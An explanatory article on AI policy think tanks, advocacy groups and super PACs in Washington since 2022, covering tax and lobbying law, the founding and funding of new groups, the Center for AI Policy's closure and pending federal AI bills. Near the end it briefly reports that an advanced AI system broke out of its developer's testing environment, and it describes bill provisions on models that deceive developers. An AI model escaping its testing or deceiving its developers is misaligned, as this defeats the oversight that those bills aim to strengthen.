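# AI policy think tanks and nonprofits in Washington, D.C., since 2022

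## What these organisations are, and what existed before 2022

AI policy think tanks and nonprofits are private organisations that try to influence how the United States governs artificial intelligence (AI). They publish research, brief congressional staff and train people for government jobs, and some also lobby or spend money on elections. Before 2022, relatively few institutions in Washington, D.C. did this work, usually as part of a broader interest in national security or civil liberties. Many more have opened since, and their aims conflict. Some want to prevent catastrophic risk, meaning mass death, loss of human control over AI or comparable harm. Others campaign against present harms such as biased automated decisions, and still others want developers to move faster under fewer rules.

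A think tank produces policy research and advice and tries to get officials to use it. It has no legal category of its own. The tax status its founders choose mostly determines what it may do in politics and whether the public can learn who pays for it.

### Charities, advocacy groups and super PACs

Most think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. As conditions of that benefit, Congress limited lobbying to "no substantial part" of a charity's activities in 1934 and barred charities from supporting or opposing any candidate for office in 1954, according to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a Congressional Research Service guide for lawmakers.

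The lobbying condition is looser than it sounds because the tax definition of lobbying is narrow. A charity lobbies when it argues for or against legislation to legislators, or urges the public to contact them about it. It generally does not lobby when it testifies at a committee's official request, discusses a broad social problem without addressing a particular bill, or talks to an agency about something other than legislation. Nonpartisan research is also exempt, and Bolder Advocacy's *Nonpartisan Analysis Fact Sheet* (2018) explains that such research can express a view on legislation if it is truly educational. Under the Treasury regulation in the eCFR, the government's online code of rules, the exception may even cover a paper that identifies legislators who oppose its view, so long as the paper does not directly encourage readers to act. A think tank can therefore publish a reasoned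 case for an AI bill and record none of the cost as lobbying.

How much real lobbying is "substantial"? By default there is no fixed number. Judges look at the whole of a charity's work, and Chung notes that courts have accepted lobbying at between 5% and 20% of expenditures. A charity that wants certainty can instead elect the expenditure test, a sliding scale based on its annual spending, though by one 2012 estimate fewer than 2% of eligible charities had done so. For a charity that spends $2 million a year, the scale works like this:

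| Slice of annual spending | Rate for all lobbying | Amount | Rate for grassroots lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 | 3.75% | $18,750 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 | 2.5% | $12,500 |
| Fourth $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 | 1.25% | $6,250 |
| Ceiling | | $250,000 | | $62,500 |

Grassroots lobbying means appeals to the public, and its allowance is part of the $250,000. If the charity spends $300,000 on lobbying, it owes $12,500, a 25% tax on the extra $50,000. It loses its exemption only if it normally spends more than 150% of either ceiling, which for lobbying as a whole is $375,000 here. The IRS judges what is normal over four years together. Large charities can spend a much smaller share of their budgets on lobbying. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the ceiling stops rising at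 $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A charity that spends $50 million a year can therefore put only 2% of its budget into lobbying.

A group that wants to lobby more than this can organise under section 501(c)(4), the category for advocacy groups. It may lobby without limit for its purpose and do some election work, as long as that is not its primary activity. "Primary" has no precise definition. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 but did not finalise them after a record number of public comments, and Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones. Donors to a 501(c)(4) generally cannot deduct their gifts, but they get more privacy. Since 2020 a 501(c)(4) has had to tell the IRS the size of each large gift but not the giver's name. An ordinary charity must give the IRS the names but can black them out in the copy it releases to the public.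 Only private foundations, charities whose money comes from limited sources, must disclose their donors publicly, so the public tax returns of most of the groups in Washington do not show who funded them.

A super PAC is a political committee that exists to spend money on elections. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision and a later appeals court ruling removed limits on independent election spending and on gifts to committees that only spend independently. Individuals, companies, unions and other committees may give as much as they like, but foreign nationals and federal contractors may not give at all, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. A super PAC may buy advertisements that tell people how to vote, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors to the Federal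 Election Commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money can stay hidden, as when a 501(c)(4) donates and the public sees only that organisation's name.

These differences explain why one network often runs two or three linked entities. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), a group that wanted to lobby heavily argued that the limit on lobbying by charities violated its freedom of speech. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the group could lobby through a 501(c)(4) and collect deductible gifts for its other work through a separate 501(c)(3). It also helps to set up both early, because a charity that loses its status through too much lobbying cannot convert into a 501(c)(4). A third entity can handle election spending, which also spares the 501(c)(4) a tax it might otherwise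 owe on that spending. A charity may not use this third entity to get around its own ban on election work.

### What lobbying reports leave out

Lobbying disclosure is a separate system from the tax code, with its own definitions. Organisations and firms that employ lobbyists must file a public report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as a paid person who makes more than one lobbying contact with a covered official and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Covered officials include members of Congress, congressional aides and senior appointees. An organisation with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter. For an outside firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income per client.

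People who do lobbying work can easily fall short of the definition of a lobbyist. The guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for the same client. One talks to officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, while the other spends 25% but talks to no officials. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client even if its fees pass the threshold.

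Those who do register must list the issues and bills they worked on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, their active lobbyists and their spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. They do not have to list the members or aides they met. Research counts as lobbying only if its author intends, when writing it, that it be used in lobbying contacts, so reports for the general public and most educational events do not count. Neither do appeals to voters or lobbying of state governments. A registrant that plans an advertising campaign urging citizens to contact their representatives must report the cost of producing the plan but not the media fees, which may be far larger.

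Most funders are also missing from lobbying filings. An organisation that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards someone else's lobbying generally has to be named only if it also actively helps plan or supervise that lobbying.

Two groups' lobbying totals may measure different things. A charity may report the figure it calculates for the IRS, which includes state and grassroots lobbying, instead of the figure under the disclosure law, which does not. A low total is also weak evidence that a group has little influence, because a think tank could spend millions on papers and conferences and report almost nothing.

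### Washington's AI policy institutions before 2022

National security specialists dominated AI policy before 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, set up a task force on AI in March 2018 under Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. The group brought together industry leaders, former officials and academics (CNAS, 2018), and it ran until 2023. RAND, a much larger research organisation based in California that later played a part in the 2023 executive order on AI, also took up the subject in 2018. For *Security 2040* (2018), RAND's programme on emerging technologies, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn studied how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war. RAND's researchers thought AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by 2040, according to *By 2040, artificial intelligence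 could upend nuclear stability* (2018). They considered AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and worried more that AI would lead people to take apocalyptic risks.

Congress created its own advisory body the same year, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce picked its 15 commissioners, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it with Work as his deputy. The main theme of its 756-page final report, published in March 2021, was competition with China, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. The commissioners wanted billions of dollars in federal spending to win that competition, and called $40 billion for research and development a "modest down payment", as quoted in VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

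When the commission closed that October, Schmidt's family nonprofit paid to keep its team going as the Special Competitive Studies Project (2021). The commission's executive director became the project's chief executive, and its bipartisan board included Work and Michèle Flournoy, a co-founder of CNAS. It planned to make recommendations on AI and other technologies that would strengthen American competitiveness. Schmidt was also investing in AI companies, including the defence startup Rebellion Defense, and Work and Flournoy advised an AI contractor, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*. A spokesperson said that lawyers would monitor potential conflicts of interest. So a technology billionaire with a stake in the outcome was already funding AI policy advice in Washington before the newer groups arrived.

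Civil-rights and digital-rights organisations, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology, came to AI through their long-standing work on surveillance and automated decisions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had pressed the commission to recommend legal limits on the use of AI. In *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021), EPIC welcomed proposals for risk assessments and an independent auditor but complained that the commissioners had not asked Congress to enact any substantive restriction. The argument over voluntary safeguards and binding rules was under way well before most of today's AI groups existed.

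Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is the institution that most resembles the later arrivals. It opened in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. That grantmaker, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), it explained that it expected demands for government action on AI to grow and thought the outcome would depend on how well informed officials were. It also thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and could feed an arms race. One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare its staff and students for key roles in the policy community.

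Open Philanthropy's reservations included a fear that CSET, by drawing attention to AI, might lead to heavy government involvement, particularly regulation, that could be premature and harmful. This suggests that the funder was not set on regulation from the start.

By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports, and further grants had raised its funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. Former employees worked at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress. CSET also pointed to citations of its research by the White House and the national security commission. These citations show that officials read the work, but not that it changed their decisions.

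The same few people often worked for several of these institutions, and sometimes were government officials themselves, which makes it harder to work out which institution changed an official's mind. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run an intelligence research agency and sat on the national security commission while leading the centre. He then led White House policy on technology and national security before becoming RAND's chief executive in July 2022, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023). CNAS (2021) lists his successor at CSET, Dewey Murdick, and a policy lead from Google as members of the CNAS task force.

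### Effective altruism and the events of November 2022

Open Philanthropy's interest in AI came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Early followers focused on causes such as global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare. Many later turned to humanity's long-term future, and to AI in particular, because they believed that advanced systems could well destroy humanity unless researchers found ways to make them follow human instructions and values. By that reasoning, even a modest reduction in the danger would be worth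 a great deal of money. The movement is loosely organised, and a group linked to it may take an EA donor's money, employ people who share the philosophy, or both. CSET took an EA donor's money, and the donor believed that Matheny broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good, but much of CSET's founding team came from jobs in intelligence, defence and academia.

Two events in November 2022 changed the setting for all of these institutions. On November 11 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest backers, and police arrested him the next month on fraud charges. On November 30 the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that AI regulation had become one of the hottest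 topics on Capitol Hill. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, several well-funded new groups had opened in Washington, most with ties to effective altruism. The movement had the most people and money ready to advise lawmakers on AI, but it was in disgrace when they began to want that advice. Daniel Colson, who had once helped run a project to start effective altruism student groups at every college, launched one of the new organisations in August 2023. By October, Matsakis wrote, he was trying to distance himself from the movement.

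## How the number of groups grew from 2022 to 2026

The number of groups had been growing rapidly for almost two years when Matsakis wrote about Washington's new AI think tanks in October 2023. Most of the arrivals up to then were new nonprofits. From 2025 on, more of the growth came from election committees, projects aimed at one party, and older organisations that opened Washington offices. The table lists ten of the better-documented arrivals, of which only seven are new organisations.

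| Date | Organisation | What was new | Founders, staff or money at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Institute for Progress | A think tank | Mission to speed up science, technology and industry |
| 2022 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | A 501(c)(3) | Founders Joan Gass and Remco Zwetsloot; $11.9 million in revenue that year |
| April 2023 | Foundation for American Innovation | An AI programme in an existing think tank | Samuel Hammond is its director as of November 2026 |
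| June 2023 | Center for AI Policy | A 501(c)(4) | Four volunteers, with Thomas Larsen as chief executive; closed in 2025 |
| August 2023 | AI Policy Institute | An advocacy and polling group | Founder Daniel Colson; anonymous donors from technology and finance |
| September 2023 | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | A think tank | Money from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation |
| Autumn 2023 | Center for AI Safety | An existing nonprofit's first federal lobbyist | Earlier grants from Open Philanthropy |
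| Late 2023 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | A 501(c)(4) | Founders Brad Carson and Eric Gastfriend; at first, Gastfriend's own money |
| July 2026 | American Innovation Policy Forum | A centre-left policy initiative | Founder Alex Roark |
| November 2026 (announced) | GovAI | A permanent Washington office | A 501(c)(3) dating from 2016; five US policy researchers |

### The first wave, 2022 and 2023

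The first two groups were probably both in place before ChatGPT came out. The Institute for Progress opened in January 2022, and AI was not its initial focus. Its *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022) opens with complaints that productivity growth has been falling since the 1970s and that the country struggles to build solar plants or extend a subway line. Its mission was to accelerate progress "while safeguarding humanity's future", which left room for both enthusiasm and worry about a new technology. Pathways to Policy's directory, *List of Organizations*, lists it alongside the Abundance Institute, another new think tank, which promotes abundance by trying to change how people think about emerging technologies.

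Horizon had the narrower purpose of training people with technical expertise and helping them find temporary posts in government. Gass and Zwetsloot set it up as an independent charity in 2022, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). The tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show revenue of $11.9 million for 2022 and expenses of only $222,000. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of that year, so Horizon's donors had probably decided to give before its release.

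Growth sped up in 2023. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter by Campos and Schiff on the donors and organisations that try to prevent extreme harm from AI, identifies three events that kept the subject in the news for months after ChatGPT's release. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, left Google and cited his growing concern about the risks. Then the heads of the top AI companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

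The Foundation for American Innovation had started its AI policy programme that April, when ChatGPT and its rival Claude struggled with basic arithmetic, as Hammond recalls in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (2026). The Center for AI Policy followed in June. None of its four volunteers had political experience. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, its launch announcement, lists Larsen as chief executive, Jason Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. The announcement describes a plan to write bills and lobby for them immediately, while other groups were still developing ideas and saving influence for later. The founders also planned to tell lawmakers openly that they were worried about human extinction.

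Three more groups appeared between August and the end of the year. Colson's AI Policy Institute published research and polls that news outlets reported within weeks, and it says it had met two dozen lawmakers by October. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy began publishing research on frontier AI in late September. The press did not yet know of Americans for Responsible Innovation when Matsakis found a job advertisement in which it said it planned to "become one of the major players influencing AI policy". Its co-founder Gastfriend and his father ran a telehealth company for addiction treatment. Colson had started a cryptocurrency company and another that found people personal assistants. Carson, a former congressman, was unusual among the founders in having worked in Congress.

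The Center for AI Safety already existed when it published its widely signed statement, and it registered its first federal lobbyist that autumn.

No group in the table exists mainly to fight current harms such as biased automated decisions. Civil-rights and digital-rights organisations had been in Washington for years and could take up this work with their existing staff, so their share of the growth is easy to miss.

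### Later arrivals

The next change came in August 2025, when Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI regulation, launched with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Groups that wanted more regulation also built political operations. One of them, Public First Action, announced a $15 million project in July 2026 to win support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

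The American Innovation Policy Forum appeared the same month, aiming to shape what Democrats stand for on AI before the 2028 election. Its founder, Roark, had worked at the Federal Communications Commission under President Biden, and former officials from the Obama and Biden administrations were to advise its fellows. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* describes a plan to hold listening sessions around the country, turn what people said into recommendations, and have the fellows brief lawmakers from the autumn. As an example of what goes wrong without such consultation, Roark cited a data centre in Utah, announced in the same month that the governor asked residents to save water in a heat wave. The developers' plans were later rolled back.

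GovAI is older than almost everything else in the table. It began at Yale University in 2016 and was sending comments on AI policy to US federal agencies by 2022, but until recently it had no permanent staff in Washington. On November 13, GovAI (2026) announced a permanent office there and said it hoped to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens in the coming years. The expansion is so far mostly a plan, but GovAI's work in the city started before the announcement. A first group of 13 full-time fellows came in autumn 2025 and 17 more in summer 2026, and GovAI also runs a part-time course for people who already work in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks.

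### Why so many groups appeared

The founders say that officials needed help, which is plausible. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) described AI as moving faster than lawmakers could understand it, as social media and the gig economy had before. Campos and Schiff found that the new attention produced a surge of demands on a small number of experts. GovAI gave the same reason for its expansion three years later.

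Most of the direct evidence of this demand, however, comes from groups with a stake in it, and it mainly shows that congressional offices were willing to talk to newcomers. The Center for AI Policy held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in its two years, which is a lot for an organisation that averaged about six full-time workers. But offices often find it easier to grant an advocate a meeting than to refuse one. Green-Lowe estimated that a typical aide covering several subjects has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that is roughly right, congressional staff had time for many introductory conversations but little detailed advice.

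The release of ChatGPT also cannot explain the groups founded before it, and funding probably explains more of those. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority years earlier, and by 2023 it had given about $330 million to reduce that risk. Campos and Schiff add that the movement's donors, who had mostly funded technical research, turned quickly to policy once the public noticed AI. People starting policy groups could therefore approach funders who were looking for policy projects.

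The four organisations founded in 2023 started with four different sources of money. Gastfriend paid for his group himself. Colson relied on anonymous donors from technology and finance. The Center for AI Policy's first money came from private donors and a grant programme called Lightspeed Grants, and it also acknowledged seed funding through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. Only the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has a documented link to Open Philanthropy's money at the start, and that link was indirect, through the $2.7 million Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities in 2022 to study AI governance. Open Philanthropy became more important later. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* now names Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, among its supporters.

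Starting a group was also cheap. A think tank needs no licence or laboratory, and a few people with savings or a modest grant can publish papers and ask for meetings. AI safety funders were also used to backing people and teams without the usual evidence of competence. They often had to, Campos and Schiff explain, because the field grew up before there were university courses or degrees in it. That habit helps explain why volunteers with no political background could get money to lobby Congress.

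Growing was more expensive. With ten employees, the Center for AI Policy needed about $1.6 million a year, more than 90% of it for staff. The center also wanted a companion charity that could take tax-deductible gifts, but in the spring of 2025 it was still waiting for IRS approval, and a donor's pledge was on hold until the approval came.

Once several groups existed, a newcomer had to offer something the others did not. Some groups divided the work by tactic. Horizon supplied people, and the AI Policy Institute supplied polls. The Center for AI Policy pushed for binding safety rules. It mostly left milder bills, such as those increasing funding for federal standards work, to Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, because it thought those two groups specialized in such bills and could do more to advance them.

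Later projects divided by party. This makes practical sense, since a Republican office may distrust a group with Democratic friends, and vice versa. But a second group that opens to make the same case to the other party adds to the count of organisations without necessarily adding new ideas.

More groups also arrived in 2025 and 2026 because AI had become far more capable and more politically important. Hammond contrasts the chatbots of April 2023 with models that now make discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in an afternoon and for a few hundred dollars. In November 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation renamed its programme Super Intelligence Policy, on the grounds that laws for such systems need new concepts and cannot just extend the debates about social media algorithms. Axios noted that by the summer of 2026 Democrats were running for office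 on AI safety platforms and pursuing moratoriums on data centres. Roark's forum could join an existing debate within a party, an option Colson and Gastfriend did not have in 2023.

### The Center for AI Policy's rise and closure

Most of these organisations have survived so far. One exception is the Center for AI Policy, whose failure is unusually well documented because its staff wrote about it.

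The centre's first year was unstable. It made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023, and much of the volunteer team left soon afterwards. Green-Lowe, who was hired to write legislation, also ended up running the organisation and raising its money. In 2024, raising money was easier than hiring. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. Finding a suitable employee took about 80 hours of work, while raising the money for that person's salary took roughly one. The centre hired as fast as it could and reached its full staff of ten in January 2025.

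The centre's donors then stopped giving. In 2025 it asked Open Philanthropy and at least seven other funders for help, but received none. By May it had about $150,000, enough for little more than a month, and Green-Lowe appealed to the public, but this did not save the centre. By comparison, Horizon spent $5.2 million in 2024 and ended the year with $20 million in assets, so it could have continued for almost four years without another gift.

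A former employee writes in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025) that "we don't really know" what the centre achieved. Besides its meetings, it held eight briefings that reached more than 150 congressional staff. It also brought university teams to the Capitol to demonstrate AI risks. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. It endorsed about a dozen bills, and was the only listed supporter of one that would have helped companies selling synthetic DNA to check their customers. That is a respectable amount of activity for a small group, but it is hard for a funder to judge, because the centre's purpose was to have a plan ready if a disaster made Congress want strong legislation, and that did not happen while it was open.

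The former employee blames both the centre and its funders, and says the centre's main mistake was hiring too quickly. People ended up in jobs that did not suit them, the centre had too little technical expertise, and staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission. Two members of the founding team left early. One team member explained that significant legislation had come to look less likely, that the team was not exciting, and that advocacy was a poor personal fit.

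In the post-mortem, the former employee complains that funders demanded exceptional leaders and long experience from advocacy groups, and so rejected nearly all of them. Funders worried that a weak group would use up the limited time that congressional staff have for the subject. The former employee doubts this, arguing that a good meeting makes the next advocate more welcome. Funders also worried that clumsy lobbying could turn AI safety into a partisan cause or lock in a bad law. The former employee largely accepts this but argues that funders overreact to it, because AI was going to become a political issue anyway, so keeping careful advocates out would not prevent polarisation.

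The former employee also thinks that funders favour research because their own backgrounds are in research. By this account, major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and less than 3% of spending on AI safety goes to direct advocacy. The spending figure is uncertain because it rests on a best guess of about $20 million out of $800 million a year, and the former employee's 90% range for the share is 1% to 15%.

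Campos and Schiff's chapter supports part of this complaint, though it does not refer to the centre. Donors who want to prevent a rare catastrophe cannot count the catastrophes they prevented, so they have to judge grants by indirect signs. Which signs they trust depends on what they already believe about AI and politics. A group's reputation among a few people can therefore matter more than its measurable results. Some funders that turned the centre down said others had told them it was a poor choice.

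Still, the centre's own failings probably explain more than any general dislike of advocacy. The former employee who wrote the post-mortem first assumed that funders opposed advocacy in general, but changed position after several people who knew the funding world said the trouble lay mainly with the centre. A former employee has little reason to invent that. Like the centre, Americans for Responsible Innovation was a 501(c)(4) from 2023 that lobbied Congress on AI, yet Open Philanthropy gave large grants to both it and its charitable arm.

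It is unclear from this comparison which difference between the two groups mattered most. A former congressman led Americans for Responsible Innovation, which worked on current harms and national security as well as emerging risks. The centre had less experienced founders and made much larger policy demands, including a federal power to stop dangerous AI projects. A better-run group with the same demands might have found funding or met the same refusals. Several people told the former employee that they would like to see someone try running such a group.

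### Why the groups are hard to count

The number of AI policy groups that opened in Washington in these years depends on what counts as opening. The table at the start of this section lists ten, including new offices, programmes and lobbyists. Seven of these are new organisations. That number falls to six if the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is counted as a programme of Rethink Priorities, which funded it, and to five if the Center for AI Policy, which no longer exists, is also left out.

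The count also depends on which date is used for each group. GovAI could be listed under 2016, when it began, 2025, when its first Washington fellows arrived, or 2026, when it announced its office there. Encode and ControlAI, two advocacy groups that also try to influence US policy, were founded in 2020 and 2023, but those dates do not show when they began serious work in Washington. Using lobbying registrations instead would leave out most think tanks and give the Center for AI Safety a start date well after its founding.

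Several people have tried to map the field, but none for Washington alone. Bernholz and Blake's *AI Civil Society Database*, a spreadsheet from Stanford University's Digital Civil Society Lab, is the earliest careful attempt. They searched news articles and the websites of organisations and funders, mostly between July and November 2023, and included organisations anywhere in the world that claimed to be developing or researching tools to make AI "safe", "responsible", "trustworthy" or "ethical". They recorded their decisions on difficult cases, such as websites in other languages and groups linked to effective altruism. The method is transparent, but it depends on how organisations describe themselves, so a think tank that wants faster AI development and never uses those four words could be left out.

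Bernholz and Blake suspected that a small, closely connected group of people might be behind hundreds of new organisations. They also thought many of these might be hybrids, with different names and legal forms but the same founders, funders or employees. These were hypotheses to test with the database, and a few facts from Washington fit them. Like Colson, Gastfriend had been involved in effective altruism, having co-founded a student group at Harvard. A source told Matsakis that in 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was coordinating with the Center for a New American Security. Tax law also encourages groups to pair a charity with an advocacy arm, so one team can easily appear on a list two or three times.

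Two other directories differ in scope. *Map of AI Safety v2* updates a 2023 chart and sorts organisations, programmes and projects into 16 categories, but it covers the AI safety community, which leaves out most groups that favour faster development. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, still in a test version in 2026, aims to cover everyone with the potential to shape American AI policy, from think tanks and congressional offices to chipmakers, investors and podcasters. Anyone may suggest an entry, and the compilers review suggestions by hand and use AI to help fill in the details. The directory is useful for finding people, but its length is a poor measure of growth because a new entry may be a person or group that was already active.

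Even with an agreed list, the number of groups would be a poor measure of their capacity. The Center for AI Policy had ten employees at its largest, and GovAI's US policy team has five researchers. Both numbers are much smaller than CSET's staff already was in 2021.

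## What the groups ask lawmakers to do

The groups' disagreements show up in bills, which have to specify which companies a rule covers, what those companies must do and who can punish them. Mission statements are a poor guide to what the groups want. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, promises to protect the public from harm while continuing to foster innovation, an aim few people in Washington would openly oppose.

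By late 2026, most of the groups' main demands were in pending bills. None of the bills in the table had become law. Any bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, emergency stop orders, limits on state laws | In two House committees since July 23, 2026; Trahan outlined a rewrite on November 19 |
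| AI Incident Reporting Act | Rep. Nathaniel Moran (R) | Reports to the Commerce Department within seven days | Introduced; a Democrat joined as cosponsor on August 20, 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Government testing before release | Introduced |
| People-First Chatbot Act | Reps. Valerie Foushee (D) and Greg Casar (D) | Safety and privacy rules for chatbots, and a right to sue | Introduced July 9, 2026 |
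| Sanders–Casar bill | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I) and Rep. Greg Casar (D) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development | Introduced |

### Licences and testing before release

Licensing is the strictest rule short of a ban. A developer may not train or release a powerful model until a regulator agrees, so the developer must persuade the regulator that the model is safe. The Center for AI Policy took this approach in its model legislation, the Responsible AI Act. The center has closed, but advocates still bring up its bill when they discuss what to propose if a serious accident makes Congress want something ambitious. One example is *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a LessWrong post by an AI safety worker.

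Of the pending bills, Hawley and Blumenthal's comes closest to licensing. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to submit any model above a set threshold of computing power to the programme before putting it on the market.

The usual objection is that such rules protect companies already big enough to comply. In *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, Gage (2026) describes the view behind the super PAC Leading the Future as the belief that rules entrench incumbents and help China. Supporters of regulation respond by proposing thresholds below which the rules don't apply. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight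 of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill reaches only a handful of companies and spares startups. That is a good answer for a ten-person startup but a weaker one for a company trying to catch up with the leaders, because it has to cross the threshold to do so.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not require developers to get a licence. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. The government would therefore have to show that a model was dangerous to stop it, whereas a licensing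 system would require the developer to show that it was safe before proceeding. This difference matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, because the Act would let the developer go ahead.

Either approach requires officials who can evaluate AI models. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Trahan and Obernolte released in June, would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The center's current budget is $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

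### Safety plans and incident reports

A milder demand is that developers write down how they manage catastrophic risk, publish the plan and follow it. California, New York and Illinois already have laws along these lines. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties would grow with its size:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on the model when it releases it, and must report serious incidents.
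- A company must also publish a safety plan and hire an auditor every year if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also hire a licensed evaluator.

A company would have to publish a safety plan only if it met both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that spent several billion dollars and sold almost nothing would be exempt.

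An unusually broad range of groups welcomed the bill. Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, praised it. So did the Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that backs Republicans, which called it "a serious step forward", according to Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases. TechNet, a technology industry association, welcomed it more cautiously as part of a continuing conversation.

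Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that companies would decide whether a high-risk model's benefits justify releasing it, despite their strong incentive to release it. The bill's text supports this objection, because evaluators would judge a company's precautions by whether the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the definition doesn't specify whose benefits count. The sponsors' best reply is that a licensed evaluator would check the largest companies' work and the Secretary could stop a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation credits the bill for giving the Secretary that power, but wants more debate about who makes the first decision.

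The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a loss of control, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or certain attempts by a model to deceive its developer within 72 hours. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

The House text of Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) gives companies seven days to report but covers far more, because it includes dangerous capabilities as well as events. Suppose a company finds in testing that its new model could help attackers break into power stations on a large scale. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so this would probably not be an incident under the FRONTIER Act, though a large developer might have to mention it in a quarterly risk summary. Under Moran's bill, the company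 would have to tell the Commerce Department within a week. It would also have to report near misses in which only luck prevented harm.

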